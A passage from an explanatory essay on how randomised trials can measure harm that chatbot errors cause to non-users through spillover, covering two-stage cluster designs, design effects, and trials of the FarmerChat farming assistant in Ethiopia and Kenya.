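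Corrections can raise or lower the missed share. A listener who knows about streak virus might phone in, and the presenter might correct himself on the next programme. If the correction reached half of the convinced listeners before they acted on the claim or told anyone, the missed share would fall from 53% to 44%. But users may be more likely than listeners to find out that an answer was wrong, because they can ask the chatbot again. If half of the misled users changed their minds after passing the claim on but before it harmed them, the number of people harmed would fall from about 4,290 to 3,290, while the missed share would rise to 70%. Because the missed share can rise when total harm falls, evaluators need to estimate the number of non-users harmed as well as their share.

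## How experiments can measure effects on non-users

An ordinary randomized trial cannot measure how much harm reaches non-users. It compares a random group of people who have a chatbot with a control group who don't, which works only if one person's access doesn't affect anyone else. When it does, statisticians call the effect *interference*, and people cause it whenever they repeat a chatbot's answers to each other.

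If both groups live in the same village, people in the control group hear the chatbot's answers from people who have it. As more of them come to believe the same false claims, the difference between the groups shrinks and the chatbot looks safer. If users told everyone and everyone believed them, both groups would be equally misinformed and the trial would show no effect.

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) compares this to persuading one person to quit smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers. Her risk of cancer falls, but she still breathes everyone else's smoke, so her case understates how much her risk would fall if the whole building quit. The paper is about teenagers and social media, but it suggests that trials of whole groups could also be valuable for studying widespread access to generative AI.

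Researchers can avoid contaminating the control group by recruiting people who don't know each other, as most online persuasion experiments do. The result is accurate for users, but the sample includes nobody who heard the chatbot's answers second-hand.

Two experiments on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, show how large the distortion can be. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran them at the same time to test the same changes to the app's sharing features. One assigned individual users at random, and people with the new features shared 7.8% more than the control group. The other sorted about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who often interacted and assigned whole clusters, and the difference was 26.6%.

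Min and colleagues attribute the gap to interference. People who receive a video often share one in return, so the new features also raised sharing in the control group. About half of the videos that one group sent within the experiment went to the other group under individual assignment, compared with about a tenth under cluster assignment. As a result, individual assignment missed more than two thirds of the effect on Kuaishou that cluster assignment detected. A trial of a farming chatbot would probably be less distorted, because advice about maize doesn't prompt a reply in the same way.

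### Four effects and two rounds of randomisation

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with interference, because vaccinating some people can also protect their unvaccinated neighbours. In *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (2008), the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects that a trial can estimate in such cases. Halloran's later review, *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (2024), explains them by comparing a population in which some people are vaccinated with one in which nobody is.

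The same comparisons work for a chatbot. In an invented example, 10% of people in villages without a farming assistant believe that fungicide cures streak virus. In other villages, researchers give the assistant to a random 30% of people. Afterwards, 20% of the users and 14% of the non-users in those villages believe the claim.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in villages with the assistant | 20% − 14% = 6 points |
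| Indirect | Non-users in villages with the assistant and people in villages without it | 14% − 10% = 4 points |
| Total | Users in villages with the assistant and people in villages without it | 20% − 10% = 10 points |
| Overall | Everyone in villages with the assistant and everyone in villages without it | 15.8% − 10% = 5.8 points |

Hudgens and Halloran's direct effect is narrower than the direct effect in earlier sections, which meant the whole change in users. The whole change in users is their total effect, because users also hear false claims from each other. The four effects are related as follows:

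total = direct + indirect = 6 + 4 = 10

overall = indirect + (share of people who use it × direct) = 4 + (0.3 × 6) = 5.8

An ordinary trial inside a village of 1,000 people would find a 6-point difference among 300 users, or 18 extra people who believe the claim. Comparing villages would show 58 extra believers, of whom 30 are users and 28 are non-users. The ordinary trial misses 40 of them. It leaves out all 28 non-users, and it undercounts users by 12 because it uses 14% as the share of users who would have believed the claim anyway, when the true share is 10%.

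To estimate all four effects, researchers randomise twice, first choosing which villages get the assistant and then which people in those villages get it. Without the second round, the non-users would be people who chose not to use the assistant, who differ from those who chose to use it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with a health chatbot for patients, the patients who adopted it were disproportionately young, male and employed. If the same happened in a village, the non-users would tend to be older and more often women. Comparing them with everyone in a control village would mix up the effects of the assistant with those of age and sex.

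The researchers in that experiment also looked for effects on non-users. They excluded every visit for which the patient had access to the chatbot, and checked whether seeing patients who had prepared with it changed how physicians treated the others. They found no effect. This is a fairly demanding test of spillover, because the chatbot's advice would have had to pass from one patient to a physician and then influence another patient's care.

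Researchers can also vary how many people in each village get the assistant. This would show whether harm to non-users rises steadily with the number of users or jumps once several acquaintances repeat the same claim. The Honduran health trial used this design, and its researchers also chose the households at random. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes how this let them estimate effects on treated and untreated villagers separately. They assumed that effects did not spread between villages, and that each person was affected only by their own lessons and the proportion of households taught in their village.

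The assumption about proportions is doubtful for chatbots, because it also matters who the users are. If the 30% includes the village's pastor or farm adviser, more people will probably hear the chatbot's mistakes, just as the choice of messenger mattered for the vaccination camps in Haryana. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (Fang and Forastiere, 2025) provides a way to estimate how treating one person affects the average outcome of the people around them, and how that effect depends on the treated person's characteristics. The paper applies the method to a Chinese experiment in which some rice farmers attended intensive sessions about weather insurance.

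Evaluators could use the same method to test whether a pastor with a chatbot misleads more people than a farmer with one. A random 30% of villagers would include few pastors, so evaluators would need to recruit pastors separately and randomise access among them.

One round of randomisation can be enough when the intermediaries are professionals, as in Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Nairobi, where only the clinical officers used the AI tool. Researchers could similarly give a chatbot to a random half of a group of radio stations and survey the listeners.

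### The cost of randomising groups

People in the same village hear the same rumours and buy from the same seed dealer, so their answers tend to be similar. The twentieth person interviewed there therefore adds less information than the first. The *design effect* is how many times more people a trial needs for this reason:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of people surveyed in each village, and *ρ* measures how alike their answers are. It is 0 if neighbours' answers are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if everyone in a village gives the same answer.

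In the invented example, belief among non-users rises from 10% to 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, researchers would need about 1,030 unrelated people in each group. The table shows what they would need if they surveyed villages and *ρ* were 0.05.

| Non-users surveyed per village | Design effect | Villages per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 248 | 1,240 |
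| 20 | 1.95 | 101 | 2,020 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 62 | 6,200 |

Interviewing more people in each village helps less and less. Surveying 100 people per village instead of 20 triples the total number of interviews but reduces the number of villages needed in each group by only 39. Even if the researchers interviewed everyone in very large villages, they would need at least 52 villages in each group.

This is a serious problem for a trial of radio stations, because all of a station's listeners form one cluster and many countries would not have 104 suitable stations. But people across a listening area are probably less alike than people in one village. If *ρ* were 0.01, 21 stations per group with 100 listeners each would be enough.

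Information from before the trial can recover some of the lost precision. Min and colleagues used earlier behaviour on Kuaishou to predict how many users would keep coming back, then measured how far the results differed from the prediction, which reduced the variance of one estimate by about 94%. A village survey would gain much less, because a single earlier interview predicts a farmer's beliefs less accurately than daily app records predict how often people will open the app.

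### The FarmerChat trials

Two large trials are testing FarmerChat, an AI farming assistant from the non-profit Digital Green. The app answers questions about crops, livestock and weather in local languages, by text, voice or picture.

The Ethiopian trial involves 317 villages (*kebeles*, the smallest administrative units) in the Oromia region, with about 2,627 farming households and 317 government farm advisers. A computer assigned the villages to three groups, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026). In 105 villages, nobody receives help to start using FarmerChat. In 106, the advisers receive training in it. In the other 106, the advisers receive the same training, and the researchers also encourage them to sign up farmers who have mobile phones. The programme began in June 2026 and will run until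 the end of 2027.

Farmers without phones can't install the app in any of the three groups, so researchers can compare the same kind of person across all the villages without a second round of randomisation.

| Comparison | What it measures for all farmers | What it measures for farmers without phones |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers trained, compared with control | The effect of advisers having the app | What reaches them through advisers |
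| Advisers trained and encouraged to sign up farmers, compared with advisers only trained | What farmers' own use adds, including anything they tell each other | What reaches them through neighbours who use the app |
| Advisers trained and encouraged to sign up farmers, compared with control | The overall effect of the programme | The whole indirect effect |

These comparisons are imperfect. A farmer without a phone may borrow one and become a user. An adviser who spends his afternoons signing up phone owners may have less time to visit everyone else, so farmers without phones could do worse even if every answer from FarmerChat were correct. That would still be an indirect effect of the programme, but improving the model's accuracy would not fix it, so the researchers would need to record advisers' visits as well as farmers' beliefs.

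It is unclear whether the trial will make these comparisons. The registration does not give the number of farmers without phones in the survey or include a plan to analyse them separately. It does include a plan to study whether the service reaches farmers whom advisers often neglect, such as women and people in remote areas. The public entry also lists the experimental design details as "Not available". Advisers are to sign up farmers in "selected villages", but the entry doesn't specify who selects the villages or how. If the researchers chose them at random within each kebele, this would be a second round of randomisation.

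The planned outcomes mostly concern benefits, such as knowledge, confidence, better farming practices and higher yields. They do not include wrong advice, unnecessary spending or false beliefs. Researchers could detect widespread harm from a fall in average yields, but not the loss of a few crops.

Even if the survey includes farmers without phones, there may be too few of them to detect a small effect. Suppose it covers three in each village and *ρ* is 0.05. With 106 villages in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 18% in the share who hold a false belief, but only about a one in three chance of detecting the 4-point rise in the invented example.

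The trial may also be less able to detect effects on farmers in general than its registration suggests. The registration gives the smallest detectable change in fertiliser use as 0.17 standard deviations, or 3.5 percentage points from a starting level of 45%. But if fertiliser use is a yes-or-no question, 0.17 standard deviations is about 8.5 percentage points.

The Kenyan trial is larger but was originally less suited to measuring effects on non-users. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a plan to study 3,000 farmers in Nakuru County, five from each of 600 villages. Half of the villages get FarmerChat, and half of the villages in each group get a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations. The researchers assigned whole villages "to minimize potential spillover effects", the same reason the Ethiopian team gives. In both trials, this is meant to keep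 the treatment from affecting the control group, which makes the estimate for users more accurate but does not measure what happens to non-users.

In April 2026 the researchers added another round of randomisation, according to an amendment in the AEA RCT Registry. Of the 300 villages with FarmerChat, 100 now get sessions to sign up other farmers, 100 get meetings where users share their experiences, and 100 get nothing more. The number of users in a village therefore depends partly on chance, as it would in a trial designed to measure spillovers.

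However, the survey covers only the farmers whom the researchers help to install the app. Comparing them across the three sets of villages will show how users fare when more of their neighbours also use FarmerChat, or when they meet to discuss it. To learn about non-users, the researchers would have to interview other people in the same villages, such as farmers without phones. Adding a few interviews in each village would be much cheaper than a new trial.

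### Measuring effects outside an open network

Social networks and radio audiences seldom have boundaries as clear as a village's, but researchers can still measure effects on outsiders. For example, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users of X in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate at least twice. Over 20 weeks, they used paid advertisements to show some of these users a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate. They intended the video to reduce harm, but the same design could detect harm that spreads.

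The researchers grouped users into clusters according to who mentioned whom, and assigned each cluster at random. They then switched each person's assignment with a probability of 18%. As a result, some people in the control group had many contacts who were eligible to see the video, while others had few. Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to the video. Only 46% of that group received it, and the researchers estimate that hate posts fell by 5.5% among those who did.

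The researchers found no indirect effect between participants. Only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants. Participants also quickly changed whom they reposted. On average, 78% of the accounts a participant reposted in one month were not among those they reposted the next month. The network the researchers had mapped before the campaign was therefore a poor guide to who influenced whom during it.

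They did find an effect outside the experiment. They chose 400 accounts that were not taking part but whose posts participants had often reposted, and proceeded as follows:

1. For each account, they calculated what share of its earlier audience the experiment had assigned to the video. This share depended partly on chance.
2. They counted how many people who used to repost the account's hate posts stopped doing so.
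3. They checked whether accounts with a larger share assigned to the video lost more of these people.
4. They simulated the random assignment 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a strong relationship.

For each extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the video, the loss of people who had reposted its hate rose by 5.4% among participants and 4.5% among non-participants. These are relative increases, so if an account would otherwise have lost 200 such non-participants, one extra percentage point would raise the loss to 209.

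Only the figure for non-participants measures an indirect effect, because some participants saw the video themselves. Hate reposts by non-participants also fell, by 2.1% per percentage point, but this drop could be due to chance.

Jahani and colleagues think that X showed the accounts' posts to fewer people once participants reposted them less, so the non-participants probably did not change their minds. The effect appeared mainly in accounts that posted relatively little, which supports this explanation because their visibility would depend more on each repost. The size of the effect therefore does not indicate how often people repeat a chatbot's mistakes in conversation.

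The method could still work for chatbots. Researchers would ask farmers without phones who they go to for advice, then give a chatbot to a random half of the people the farmers name. By chance, one farmer might have three of her four sources in the chatbot group, while another has only one. If false beliefs were more common among farmers with more sources in the chatbot group, that would be evidence of an indirect effect. The researchers would only need to map the sources of the people they survey, not the whole district. They would have to ask about those sources again during the trial, in case the sources change as quickly as they did on X.

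### Contact between villages, low take-up and slow harms

A village trial is reliable only if villages don't influence each other, but the woman who heard the Malawian presenter might sell her maize at a market that serves ten villages, some in the control group. If such contact raised belief in the control villages from 10% to 12%, the indirect effect in the invented example would appear to be 2 points instead of 4. Researchers can leave space between the groups or combine neighbouring villages into larger clusters, but then they have fewer clusters to compare.

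Two-stage randomisation may be impossible when people do not fall into separate groups. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention*, which covers research on people who use drugs, explains that if each group consists of one person's closest contacts, someone can belong to several groups. Researchers then cannot assign one group to treatment without also treating part of another.

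A trial can also fail because too few people use the chatbot. Felton describes a 2026 trial that asked whole groups to deactivate social media. Only about a third of the group members outside the main sample did so. If only a third of the people offered the farming assistant used it, one villager in ten would be a user instead of three in ten, and the indirect effect might fall from 4 points to about 1.3. Researchers would need about eight times as many people to detect the smaller effect.

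Statistical methods can separate direct and indirect effects when some people ignore their assignment. *A Bayesian machine learning approach to direct and spillover effects* (2026) develops one for trials that assign whole groups to treatment. But in one of its simulations, take-up was between about 75% and 89% in most treated groups. A method that works well at that level may give very imprecise results if only a third of people take part.

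Slow harms are also hard to measure with experiments. Most social media trials last one to three weeks and ask long-standing users to quit, although researchers usually want to know what years of use have done. Felton points out that quitting may not undo habits that people formed when they joined. The FarmerChat trials are better in both respects because they introduce the app to farmers and follow them for more than a year.

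Even a long trial can miss changes in institutions. In one of Felton's examples, news outlets publish more negative stories because people share them, which affects even readers who have quit social media. Similarly, if radio stations across Malawi stopped employing agronomists because presenters had chatbots, listeners in both the treatment and control districts would get worse advice, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the harm. Before-and-after studies of whole countries might detect such a change, though with less certainty about its cause. Felton therefore recommends combining cluster trials with other kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses.

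### Models that change during a trial

FarmerChat will probably change before the Ethiopian trial ends. Agency Fund's *Digital Green* describes plans to test new features in Kenya, India and Nigeria and then introduce the improvements everywhere the app is used. IFPRI, the research institute that leads the Kenyan trial, is also working with Digital Green to refine FarmerChat between 2025 and 2027. So the trials will measure the average effect of several versions, and farmers may be using a different one by the time the results appear.

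Researchers could keep the original version running in some villages, but withholding a correction would be hard to justify once they knew the old version gave dangerous advice. They could instead record which version answered each question, save the answers and survey farmers more often. If an error disappeared from the app in March but was still common among farmers without phones in June, the average for the whole trial would hide the difference between the two periods. With the saved answers, evaluators could also ask the newest version the same questions and check whether it still made the mistakes that had spread.

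Farmers and advisers in the control villages can also start using ChatGPT or another chatbot, and over 18 months some probably will. The trial will then measure what FarmerChat adds to whatever AI people already use, which may be much less than the effect of AI as a whole. This is less of a problem in rural Ethiopia, where few people use chatbots so far, than it would be in the United States.

### Consent from people who never enrolled

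Users can read about a trial's risks, agree to take part and withdraw later, but a non-user may hear the chatbot's answer from a neighbour before she knows about the trial. Warning everyone in advance would be more respectful, but it could make people doubt what they hear, and then researchers would no longer be measuring how errors normally spread.

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they assign whole communities to treatments. Under the Ottawa Statement (2012), a set of ethical guidelines for cluster trials, someone with authority over the group, such as a community leader, can give permission, but this does not replace participants' own consent. It is less clear what researchers owe a non-participant who hears a false claim from a participant.

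An ethics board approved the study of hate speech in Nigeria, but the main risk to the 400 outside accounts was that fewer people would repost them. An experiment that gave chatbots to radio presenters to measure how many listeners lose their crops would be much harder to justify.

Researchers can avoid adding to the harm by studying a chatbot that people would get anyway and randomising only which districts get it first. They could instead randomise a safeguard. For example, if presenters already read chatbot answers on air, researchers could pay for an agronomist to check those answers at a random half of the stations. No listener would hear more errors because of the trial. The difference between the two groups of listeners would show how much harm came from the errors the agronomist caught, but not from those she missed.

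Researchers would still have to decide what to do if they found that listeners held a dangerous belief. They could correct the people they interviewed and ask the station to broadcast a correction, but they would not know whom those listeners had already told.
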